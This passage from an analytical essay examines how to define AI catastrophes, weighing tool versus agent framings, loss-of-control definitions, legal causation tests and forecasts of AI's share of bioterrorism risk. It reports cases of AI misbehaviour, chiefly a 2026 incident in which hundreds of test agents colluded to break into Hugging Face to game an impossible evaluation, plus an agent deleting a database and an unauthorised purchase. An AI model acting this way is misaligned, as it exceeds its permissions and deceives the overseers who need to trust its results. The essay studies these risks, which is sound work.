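People who worry most about AI as an agent also don't adopt the agent-only rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting the development of AI that far surpasses humans, mainly because they fear it would take over. But their overview of AI risks includes malicious people using AI to develop new biological weapons, which they count among the dangers of AI as an increasingly capable tool. They think humanity could probably survive those dangers, whereas AI that doesn't remain a passive tool could permanently disempower everyone. The essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly holds that AI with goals of its own presents the clearest cases of existential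 catastrophe, but lists malicious use as another type of risk. In both works, the distinction between tool and agent is about how bad things could get, so it can't separate the test cases, which all end with several million dead.

### When control counts as lost

One could repair the rule by dropping the word "agent" and asking whether people had lost control of the AI system. This avoids speculation about the system's goals, but definitions of loss of control differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining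 it.

The European wording is much broader. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A literal reading of the Code would cover both cases, because people failed to direct the system reliably. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic" risk with a significant impact on the EU market.

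A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control to include an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". If attackers got a system to break its developer's rules, it would fit this definition even though it was doing what its operators wanted. A delegated attack could therefore count as loss of control under the bill, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the attackers would still be in control. A definition can separate misuse from loss of control only if it specifies whose control matters.

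Stix and colleagues propose three grades in place of a single definition:

- *Deviation:* the system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control:* the damage is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- *Strict loss of control:* the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

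They arrived at these grades by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had an outcome concrete enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Two of the 12 ended in engineered pandemics and four in human extinction. The team wanted to place each scenario by *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They used cost as a stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

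score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale corresponds to 550 trillion dollars. The "deviation" category ends at about 1.4 billion dollars, or a score of 62, a threshold the team adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. An event a thousand times as costly would score about 82. All 12 scenarios were above the threshold, eight of them bounded and four strict. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control", as researchers use the term, doesn't cover minor events. They may be right, but researchers are also unlikely to write detailed scenarios about minor mishaps.

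An AI-initiated attack that killed several million people would be a bounded loss of control in the scheme of Stix and colleagues, but the scheme handles persistence badly in such a case. Persistence has two parts, the difficulty of stopping the AI system from doing further harm and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started, and a single cost figure hides the difference between them. That difference could be large in a pandemic, since someone might switch the system off within an hour while the virus went on spreading for years.

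The grades also don't show whether AI was the agent, because an attack that a person delegates to AI and one that AI initiates could do the same damage and be equally hard to stop. Stix and colleagues say loss of control can result from a pure malfunction, so it doesn't require a harmful goal.

### Hired agents, human helpers and released systems

The agent-only rule therefore needs a definition of "agent". The AI-initiated attack appears twice in the table below because an AI system might need people to do the physical work. The last two rows concern a person who deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent.

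| Case | Whose goal the harm is | Who chooses the means | Who carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive help | The attackers | The attackers, with AI advice | The attackers |
| Delegated attack | The attackers | Mostly AI agents | Mostly AI agents |
| AI-initiated attack, no helpers | The AI system | The AI system | The AI system |
| AI-initiated attack, human helpers | The AI system | The AI system | Largely people, who may not know the purpose |
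| Release with orders to do harm | The person who releases the agent | The AI agent | The AI agent |
| Release without such orders | The AI agent, if anyone | The AI agent | The AI agent |

In the delegated attack, the pandemic is an AI catastrophe if agency means choosing the methods or carrying out the steps, but not if it means having the goal. The question may be badly put, though, since most people would say that someone who pays for a murder and the killer they hire are both agents, and would see no need to choose between them.

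Carrying out the steps is the weakest of the three candidates. A laboratory machine that runs a fixed program carries out steps, but nobody would call it the agent. Choosing the means is more plausible, but it is a matter of degree. Attackers could give an AI system a detailed plan, a rough outline or only the desired result. They could also do all the work themselves but follow a plan that a chatbot proposed. An investigator would have to decide how much of the planning an AI system must do to count as the agent, and any threshold would be arbitrary.

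Human helpers complicate the distinction between tool and agent. An AI system with the goal of causing a pandemic might pay people to do ordinary-looking jobs without telling them the purpose. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger imagined something similar, ransomware (malicious software that extorts money) that pays people to install it on other computers and to improve it. Stix and colleagues likewise expect that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. If agency meant carrying out the steps, the helpers would be the agents and the AI would not, which is clearly wrong. Under Torres's definition only technologies can be tools, but helpers who know nothing of the plan play much the same role.

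If the helpers understood the plan and shared its aim, they would be intervening actors, people whose free and deliberate acts come between the AI system and the harm. Some humans would also have wanted the pandemic. Human and artificial agents would then share a goal, and the rule would again require a choice that there is no good reason to make.

The deliberate release of an AI agent resembles a delegated attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI agents, which act autonomously in pursuit of open-ended goals, from tools such as hammers and toasters, but they classify deliberate release as malicious use. Their example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after GPT-4 in 2023. Its creator turned the model into an autonomous agent and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it was far too limited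 to do any damage. A more capable successor that caused a pandemic would have chosen every step itself, but in pursuit of a goal its creator had set.

Malicious use is a less natural category for some of the other people Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They suggest that someone might release a powerful AI system because of an ideological belief in faster technological progress or a conviction that AI systems deserve freedom. That person could be horrified if the system then caused a pandemic. The release would have been extremely reckless, but no human would have wanted the pandemic, so in that respect the event would belong with the AI-initiated attack.

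### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

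Nobody had ordered the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at the research non-profit METR and one at Redwood Research, the agents with impossible problems were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, so passing can't have been their only goal.

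These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. They didn't notice it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had.

The agents chose the means and carried out the steps, but it is less obvious whose goal they were pursuing. OpenAI wanted them to solve the problems in its tests, but they pursued a passing score by any available route. This difference counts against a defence that a supporter of the tool view could offer, which is that OpenAI set the tests and the agents merely tried too hard to pass them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations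 to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, OpenAI would have unintentionally helped to produce the agents' goal. This would matter a great deal for blame, but it wouldn't mean that OpenAI had wanted the break-in.

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that "Did any person want the harm?" is a better question than "Whose goal was it?" Judging by the investigators' findings, no person wanted it. If AI agents with a harmless research assignment caused a pandemic because it somehow helped them finish, their final goal might have come from the scientists who gave the assignment, and the agents might have had no interest in killing anybody. This would still be very different from a delegated attack, in which people ask for a pandemic and get one. Torres makes the related point that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without any malevolence if people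 were in the way of its goals.

Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. It fits the literal wording of the European Code, since OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably. It doesn't fit a definition that requires control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain, because the attack subsided within days, after many of the agents' runs had ended. In Stix and colleagues' scheme, the grade would depend partly on the cost, whereas the investigation examined the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her informed personal judgement. A definition that covered only irreversible losses of control would not show how close this incident came to being one.

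### Agents with less supervision

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an AI agent. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree. So does Chin (2025), whose *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a wide spectrum between risks that come from humans and risks that come from AI. Chin still attributes the weapons risk to humans, because a malicious person is using a capable model.

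If an AI counts as the agent whenever it chooses the methods or carries out the steps, the agent-only rule will exclude less misuse as people supervise AI systems less. A group that today would have to carry out a chatbot's advice itself might later hand the whole job to AI agents. The resulting pandemic would then count as an AI catastrophe, even though the group's intentions were the same. Anyone who adopted the rule to keep terrorism out of AI risk would probably find this unacceptable.

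Whether any person wanted the harm is a more stable test, because the answer doesn't change when attackers delegate more of the work to AI. But applying this test just amounts to distinguishing misuse from unintended harm. Calling the AI system a "tool" then adds no reason to exclude misuse from AI risk, so excluding it requires a separate argument.

It may also be hard to find out what people wanted. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But after a pandemic, the attackers might have destroyed their instructions to the AI agents, and the remaining evidence could look much like the work of agents that nobody had told to do harm.

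Who runs an AI agent affects who can be relied on to limit it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the access and permissions their work requires. A company that wants its agents to stay within bounds has good reason to do this. Attackers who run their own agents will give them all the access they can use, so any limits have to come from someone else, such as the model's developer or the laboratories and suppliers whose services the agents need.

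## Causes, enabling conditions and the share of risk due to AI

A tool can be a cause of harm. If burglars could not have opened a door without a crowbar, the crowbar was one cause of the break-in, even though only the burglars intended it. Calling the AI system in an attack a mere tool therefore does not settle how much it contributed.

There are at least four standards for attributing a pandemic to AI: AI was involved in some way; it was a but-for cause, meaning that the pandemic would not have happened without it; it contributed materially; or it is the factor people would name if asked for *the* cause. The answers differ between substitutable help, where the attackers get from AI only what a library would have given them, and decisive help, without which they would have failed.

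### Involvement

Involvement is the easiest standard to meet. In 2025, Indian police investigated an alleged bioterrorism plot in which a doctor and others had reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to research how to make a deadly toxin. If the allegations are true, AI was involved, but according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays an article in The Guardian, it isn't clear whether the tools' answers contributed anything to the alleged attempt.

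Involvement is too broad a standard for defining an AI catastrophe, because it covers substitutable help, decisive help and even asking a chatbot to translate an email. It is still useful in practice because investigators can often establish from chat records that AI was involved before they know what difference it made.

### But-for causes

The but-for test is much more demanding. A court considers whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Decisive help passes the test by definition, and substitutable help fails it.

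The test would be difficult to apply to a real attack. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defendant who destroys a tugboat's life preserver before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To know whether this made a difference, a court would have to know whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver and thrown it far enough in time. Similarly, chat records could show what an AI system told the attackers, but not what the attackers would have done if it had refused. They might have given up, tried another chatbot or recruited a biologist.

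Whether the pandemic would have happened without AI also depends on what "without AI" means. It could mean that this AI system had refused to help, that its developer had never released it, or that no AI system could give such help. If a rival's chatbot would have given the same answers, the system's help was replaceable in the first two cases but may have been decisive in the third.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, yet hardly anyone would call it a cause. The attackers in the decisive-help case also needed electricity, and nobody would call the result an electricity catastrophe. So even if AI is a but-for cause of a catastrophe, that isn't enough to make it an AI catastrophe.

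Lawyers sometimes ask only whether the wrongful aspect of an act caused the harm. Suppose a falling tree hits a speeding train, but would have missed it at any other speed, faster or slower. Breaking the speed limit as such was therefore not necessary for the accident. Similarly, a developer might have neglected a safeguard that the attackers would have got past anyway. Its system's help would then be a but-for cause of the pandemic, but its negligence would not.

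### Material contribution

The but-for test also leaves out some apparently obvious causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough, then neither was necessary. A simple but-for test therefore implies that neither caused the damage, which courts find absurd. If instead one fire destroys the house shortly before the second arrives, most people would say that the first caused the damage, even though the second would have destroyed the house anyway.

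Substitutable help can be very like the first fire. The attackers used information from the chatbot that they would otherwise have found in the library. The AI system contributed to the pandemic, even though the pandemic would have happened without it.

Legal theorists have proposed a test that handles such cases, called the *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) test. Something is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it, even if another group could also have produced the harm. The chatbot's answers pass this test if the attackers' actual plan depended on them, regardless of what was in the library, but fail if they contained only what the attackers already knew.

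Another approach is to describe the harm more precisely. If AI help brought an attack forward by a year, it would be a but-for cause of a pandemic *in that year*, even if the group would eventually have succeeded without it. A year's delay could matter a great deal if a vaccine was on the way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that describing the harm in enough detail seems to make everything the cause of everything else.

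American legal reformers tried a looser test, which requires only that an act be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The encyclopedia calls this test circular and vague, and says that it works in the case of the two fires mostly because it lets people follow their intuitions. The same criticism applies to "material contribution", and similar phrases appear in some AI laws. This test can be stricter or looser than the but-for test. It would probably exclude the translated email even if the attackers had needed the translation, but it could include help that they relied on heavily and could have got elsewhere.

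### Why people name the attackers

When people ask for the cause of an event, they usually want one factor, or a few, from a very long list. Oxford Royale's teaching page *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* gives the standard example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A fire started by a dropped match also needs oxygen and something to burn, but people call only the match the cause, because the other two are normally there. Hart and Honoré called such normal factors conditions. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they thought courts take this distinction from ordinary causal judgment.

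Whether a factor counts as normal depends on the setting. If a fire broke out in a factory process that has to run without oxygen, an engineer would name the oxygen as the cause. It is abnormal today for a chatbot to give decisive help with a biological attack, partly because developers train their systems to refuse. If such help were available everywhere for decades, people might come to see it as a background condition, like oxygen in an ordinary fire, and name only the attackers as the cause.

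Suppose a few groups try to cause a pandemic every year and always fail, until one succeeds with AI's help. People explaining why this group attacked will talk about its members and their motives, but people explaining why its attack succeeded when earlier ones failed will probably name the AI system. Both explanations could be right. According to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Wex Malone found that only practical interests, which vary with the context, determine which cause people call "the cause".

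Hart and Honoré's second principle supports naming the attackers as the cause. They held that a later person's free, voluntary and informed act displaces earlier contributions, so the harm becomes that person's doing. The common law has a similar rule. According to the encyclopedia, the intervening actor must act after the defendant and with great culpability, which usually means intending the harm. The actor must also be a responsible agent who is free from coercion and doesn't get the motive from the defendant.

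The attackers meet all these conditions in the decisive-help case, provided that they already wanted a pandemic. Their act therefore displaces the developer's earlier release of the system. If the chatbot had talked them into the attack, the condition about motive would be in doubt. In a delegated attack, the AI agents act last, but they could displace the people who gave the orders only if they counted as responsible agents themselves. The common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if someone intended it would also support holding the attackers responsible.

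The rule gives different results where no human intends harm. If careless scientists let a pathogen escape from AI-assisted research, their negligence would not displace earlier contributions. If an AI system started a pandemic that no human wanted, no person's deliberate act would come between the system and the harm. Human helpers who didn't know the system's purpose wouldn't be culpable enough to displace its contribution.

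| Standard | Substitutable help | Decisive help |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Yes | Yes |
| But-for cause | No | Yes |
| Material contribution | Yes, if the attackers' actual plan relied on it | Yes |
| The cause | Hardly ever | Usually the attackers instead, though AI may explain why attacks began to succeed |

### Enabling harm, and supplying people who do it

Philosophers draw a related distinction between doing harm and enabling it. A person does harm by starting or sustaining the process that leads to it, and enables harm by removing an obstacle or providing a means that somebody else uses. Many people think that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, other things being equal. AI advice to attackers looks like enabling, because it gives them knowledge or skills they needed and lacked. When AI agents carry out the attack, they take part in the process itself, so "enabling"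 no longer describes their role well.

These distinctions can be subtle in the worsened outbreak, where AI makes a natural epidemic deadlier. AI-driven misinformation that stops a health campaign from working resembles tying up a lifeguard while someone drowns. The encyclopedia calls this double prevention, and says that the law often treats the person who stopped the lifeguard as a cause of the death. A monitoring system that raises no alarm is more like a bystander who doesn't swim out. The law usually imposes no liability for such omissions, but there are exceptions, such as when someone has undertaken to help. A company that sold the monitoring system to a health agency might well fall under that exception.

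The main objection to holding only the attackers responsible is that people also hold suppliers responsible for wrongdoing they could foresee. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a customer who has just announced that he will shoot his neighbour, few would excuse the shopkeeper because the customer acted freely. In some jurisdictions, when another person's act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, courts consider whether the defendant could have foreseen that act.

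AI developers would find it hard to claim that they couldn't foresee an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites OpenAI's warning that its models might soon give novices real help in making known biological threats. A general warning is weaker than the shopkeeper's knowledge of a particular customer, since the developer may not know which of its millions of users is dangerous. But it shows that the company had this kind of harm in mind.

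The encyclopedia criticises foreseeability as a test of causation because it measures culpability, which courts have to assess anyway. If that is right, the objection shows only that a developer can share the blame for a pandemic, not that its system was *the* cause. Defenders of Hart and Honoré can accept this, because their principle is about whose doing a particular harm was, and a harm can be one person's doing and partly another's fault.

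The principle has a more serious limitation when applied to risk, because it applies to past events in which an identifiable person made a free choice. A developer deciding whether to release a system is dealing with many users, and if enough people can use it to cause a pandemic, somebody may well try. Each attacker would choose freely, but the overall probability of an attack would still depend on how many people could carry one out.

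### Turning the but-for test into a number

Courts that can't establish what would have happened without an act sometimes ask whether the harm would have had the same *chance* of happening. Risk analysts can do this with figures. If R₀ is the risk without AI's contribution and R₁ is the risk with it, the share of the risk attributable to AI is

attributable share = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

The same formula can be written as 1 − R₀/R₁, so AI's share depends only on the ratio of the two risks. If AI doubles a risk, AI's share is 50%. If AI multiplies the risk by five, the share is 80%, and if it multiplies the risk by ten, the share is 90%.

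The best-known figures come from a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The share of the risk attributable to AI would then be (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80%.

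The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. Measured against the same 0.3% baseline, AI's share of that risk is 76%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% when experts also assumed that AI companies protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and that the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. That reduces AI's share to 25%.

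Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, modelled epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. He estimated that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan, with no further safeguards. On these estimates, AI would account for 85% of the risk in that scenario. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% put AI's share at 83%.

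The model multiplies the number of people able to make a virus, the probability that one of them tries in a given year, and the probability that an attempt becomes an epidemic. In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, mainly because he assumes that the people AI newly enables are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, assumed in their overview that risk grows in proportion to the number of capable people.

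AI's share of the risk is somewhat less sensitive to guesswork than the risks themselves. Righetti puts the probability that an attempt becomes an epidemic at about 20% in both scenarios. If the true figure were 5%, both risks would be a quarter as large, but AI's share would stay the same. The estimates of the risks are extremely uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI. One can't calculate a range for the share from these two alone, because many of the same uncertain assumptions affect both.

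### What the baselines assume

The institute's 0.3% was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it included the risk from whatever AI the experts already expected by then. The 80% figure therefore does not compare a world with AI to one without it, though it seems to. If the experts thought the risk without any AI would be 0.2%, AI's total share in the high-capability scenario would be 87%.

The safeguards estimate also has a problem with its baseline. Screening orders for genetic material would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. The 0.3% doesn't assume such screening, so it is too high for the no-AI risk in a world that has it. If the safeguards reduced that risk to 0.2%, AI's share of the remaining 0.4% would be 50%, twice the share in the first calculation.

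Righetti's figures leave out states, larger organisations and some other kinds of biological attack. AI's share of the risk from lone attackers might be high because they need the most help. A state with its own laboratories and scientists might gain much less, so 85% shouldn't be read as AI's share of all biological risk.

All these figures are conditional judgements of how much of the risk would be due to AI if it acquired certain abilities. A fivefold or sevenfold increase in risk implies that AI accounts for at least 80% of the risk, so scenarios that assume such increases only weakly confirm one another when they give similar results. The two sources also aren't independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped with a survey for Righetti's report.

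One of the conditions has already been met, which gives a rough check on the 80%. The institute reported that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top-performing team on the virology test in April 2025, several years before most participants expected it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which a new panel of 77 experts and forecasters still gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The panels were different, and the second panel's forecast also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. Still, one would expect a higher number if the test result had quintupled the risk, so 80% should not be taken as AI's current share.

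### What the share can miss

The attributable share can understate how often AI is a cause. Suppose AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Over a thousand years, there would be 15 epidemics on average instead of three, and the extra 12, or 80%, would be attributable to AI. But the attackers behind the other three might also have used AI to get information they could have found elsewhere. AI would then be one of the causes of all 15 under the NESS test.

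AI might also prevent some epidemics, for example by helping health agencies spot outbreaks sooner. Suppose it prevented one of the original three and made 13 new ones possible. The total would still be 15 and the attributable share would still be 80%, but 13 of the 15, or 87%, would not have happened without AI. The attributable share measures AI's net effect on the number of epidemics, so it can understate both how many AI makes possible and how many it prevents.

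The shares of risk due to different factors can add up to far more than 100%, because a single pandemic can depend on several factors at once. If AI's share is 80%, the other factors aren't limited to the remaining 20%. For example, without people trying to cause a pandemic, there would be no risk of a deliberate one, so the attackers' share of that risk is 100%. A supplier whose materials every attacker needed would also have a share of 100%. A high share for AI is therefore no evidence against calling the pandemic a biological catastrophe.

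### What trials with novices have found

Forecasts like these depend on how much AI helps people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus.

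Access to LLMs made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

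If the risk of an attack rose in the same proportion as success on a typical task, a multiplier of 1.42 would give AI a share of about 30%. The upper end of the interval would give 62%, and at the lower end AI would reduce the risk. These results are well below 80%, but the comparison is rough. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, as a real group would.

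The trial bears more directly on Righetti's scenario, since he co-authored it and had defined his threshold as the result of a randomised trial. His 85% applies only if AI enables an additional 10% of graduates to synthesise a virus like influenza. Hong and colleagues found no gain in completion of the whole core sequence. In cell culture, one of the sequence's three tasks, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, but growing cells is only one step in making a virus. The trial wasn't an exact test of the threshold, because the participants were mostly undergraduates and the tasks were a simplified model of the process, but it gives little reason to think mid-2025 models had crossed it.

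Tests outside the laboratory had suggested otherwise. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, contrasts the laboratory trial with a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. If that gain carried over fully to attacks, the share of risk due to AI would be about 76%, but Hong and colleagues' results suggest that much of it does not carry over to laboratory work.

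The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had also expected more. Before the results came out, their median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, the median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change for such a surprising result. Nearly half of the 65 did not change their estimates.

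Parry and colleagues then asked what a more alarming trial would mean. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, the median forecast was 0.7%. It was 0.3% if only 5% of the LLM group succeeded. So the forecasters thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, giving AI a share of 57% where a direct conversion of the trial result would give 80%. This makes sense if attackers need much more than laboratory skill. It also means that success rates in a trial shouldn't be fed into the formula as if they were risks. (The survey's "human-caused" outbreaks include accidental releases, so some of this risk isn't misuse at all.)

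The trial may understate what AI could do for attackers now, partly because its participants were novices. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security quoted by Digi24, similarly thinks that AI amplifies existing expertise in organisations that already have researchers and laboratories. A trial of novices could therefore miss the people for whom AI's help is most likely to be decisive.

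The other reason is the age of the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that required choosing a method and materials before the hands-on work began. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the LLM group with the right materials, but only 29 had combined suitable materials with a workable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

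This weakens the argument that the novices were held back by a lack of practical skill that no chatbot can convey. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that trials with newer models could find a larger effect, which seems likely but is still a prediction. Better advice would have given more participants a chance at the hands-on stage, but more than half of those with a workable plan failed there.

### The same pandemic in different surroundings

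Whether AI's help is substitutable or decisive depends on what else is available, so the same attack could change category without any change to the AI system. If a group can get the help it needs only from one company's chatbot, that help is decisive. If a publisher brought out a manual with the same information, the chatbot's help would become substitutable. If the authorities withdrew the manual, the chatbot's help would be decisive again. Restricting other sources of dangerous knowledge can therefore make an AI system more of a cause, even as it makes an attack less likely overall.

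A second chatbot makes the attributable share harder to assign. Suppose the annual risk is 0.3% with no capable AI system and 1.5% with either or both of two equally helpful ones. Removing one system leaves the risk at 1.5%, so each has an attributable share of zero. Removing both lowers the risk to 0.3%, so together they have a share of 80%. Each developer could truthfully say that its own product added no risk, although the two together were responsible for most of it. As in the case of the two fires, this is a good reason not to apply the simple but-for test to one product at a time.

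Developers do make such comparisons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned, only on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. To assess the marginal risk of releasing Beam, the company compared Beam's help with that of Kimi K3, an existing model. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. If both had helped a great deal, the comparison could still have shown almost no difference. It is useful for deciding whether another release would increase the risk, but it can't establish how much of the risk is due to AI.

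Safeguards also change the share of risk due to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, that share fell from 76% to 25% with safeguards in place. The experts imagined AI that could teach the same skills in both cases, but the safeguards made those skills harder to obtain and use.

AI's share of a risk can fall even as the total risk rises. Suppose that cheap laboratory equipment made attacks so easy that the annual risk without AI rose from 0.3% to 1.2%, while the risk with AI rose from 1.5% to 1.6%. AI's share would drop from 80% to 25%, the same as under the safeguards, but the total risk would be four times the 0.4% that the experts expected with safeguards. Anyone who reports AI's share of a risk should therefore report the size of the risk too.

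## Risks, risk factors and double counting in forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains probably the best-known table of existential risks. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Included in that total are a 1 in 30 chance from engineered pandemics and a 1 in 10 chance from "unaligned" AI. If people used an AI system to engineer a pandemic from which humanity never recovered, it would count as an engineered pandemic, because the harmful aim would be theirs and not the system's. Evidence that AI makes such attacks easier is therefore a reason to raise the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, not the 1 in 10 for AI.

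A pandemic that an AI system started for its own reasons would presumably count under unaligned AI, even if the pathogen were the same. One can draw the same distinction for smaller catastrophes, like those in the test cases.

Ord calls something a *risk factor* if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. The idea comes from public health, where doctors treat heart disease as a cause of death and smoking as a risk factor for it. His main example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity directly but could make several other catastrophes more likely. To measure a factor's contribution, he compares the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were as low as possible:

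contribution = P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its minimum)

This resembles the numerator in the formula for the attributable share, except that it covers every route to catastrophe at once. The result doesn't belong in Ord's table as another row, because the existing rows already include it. If half of the 1 in 30 depended on help from AI, an extra row for AI-assisted pandemics at 1 in 60 would count that half twice.

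So AI can be both a risk and a risk factor in the same table. This works as long as everyone who uses the table defines the AI row as narrowly as Ord does, but many forecasters define it more broadly.

### Origin, spread and failed defences

AI could also affect the same catastrophe at several points. Shahar Avin and co-authors allowed for this in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018) by describing each scenario in three parts: the critical system under threat, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, used stages instead. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then kill the remaining survivors. The matching defences are prevention, response and resilience, and humanity dies out only if all three fail:

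P(extinction) = P(origin) × P(global scale | origin) × P(extinction | global scale)

The test cases stop well short of extinction, so only their origin and growth matter. Decisive help from AI makes an outbreak more likely, and so does AI-assisted research from which a pathogen leaks. In the worsened outbreak, AI plays no part in the origin but makes a local epidemic more likely to become a pandemic.

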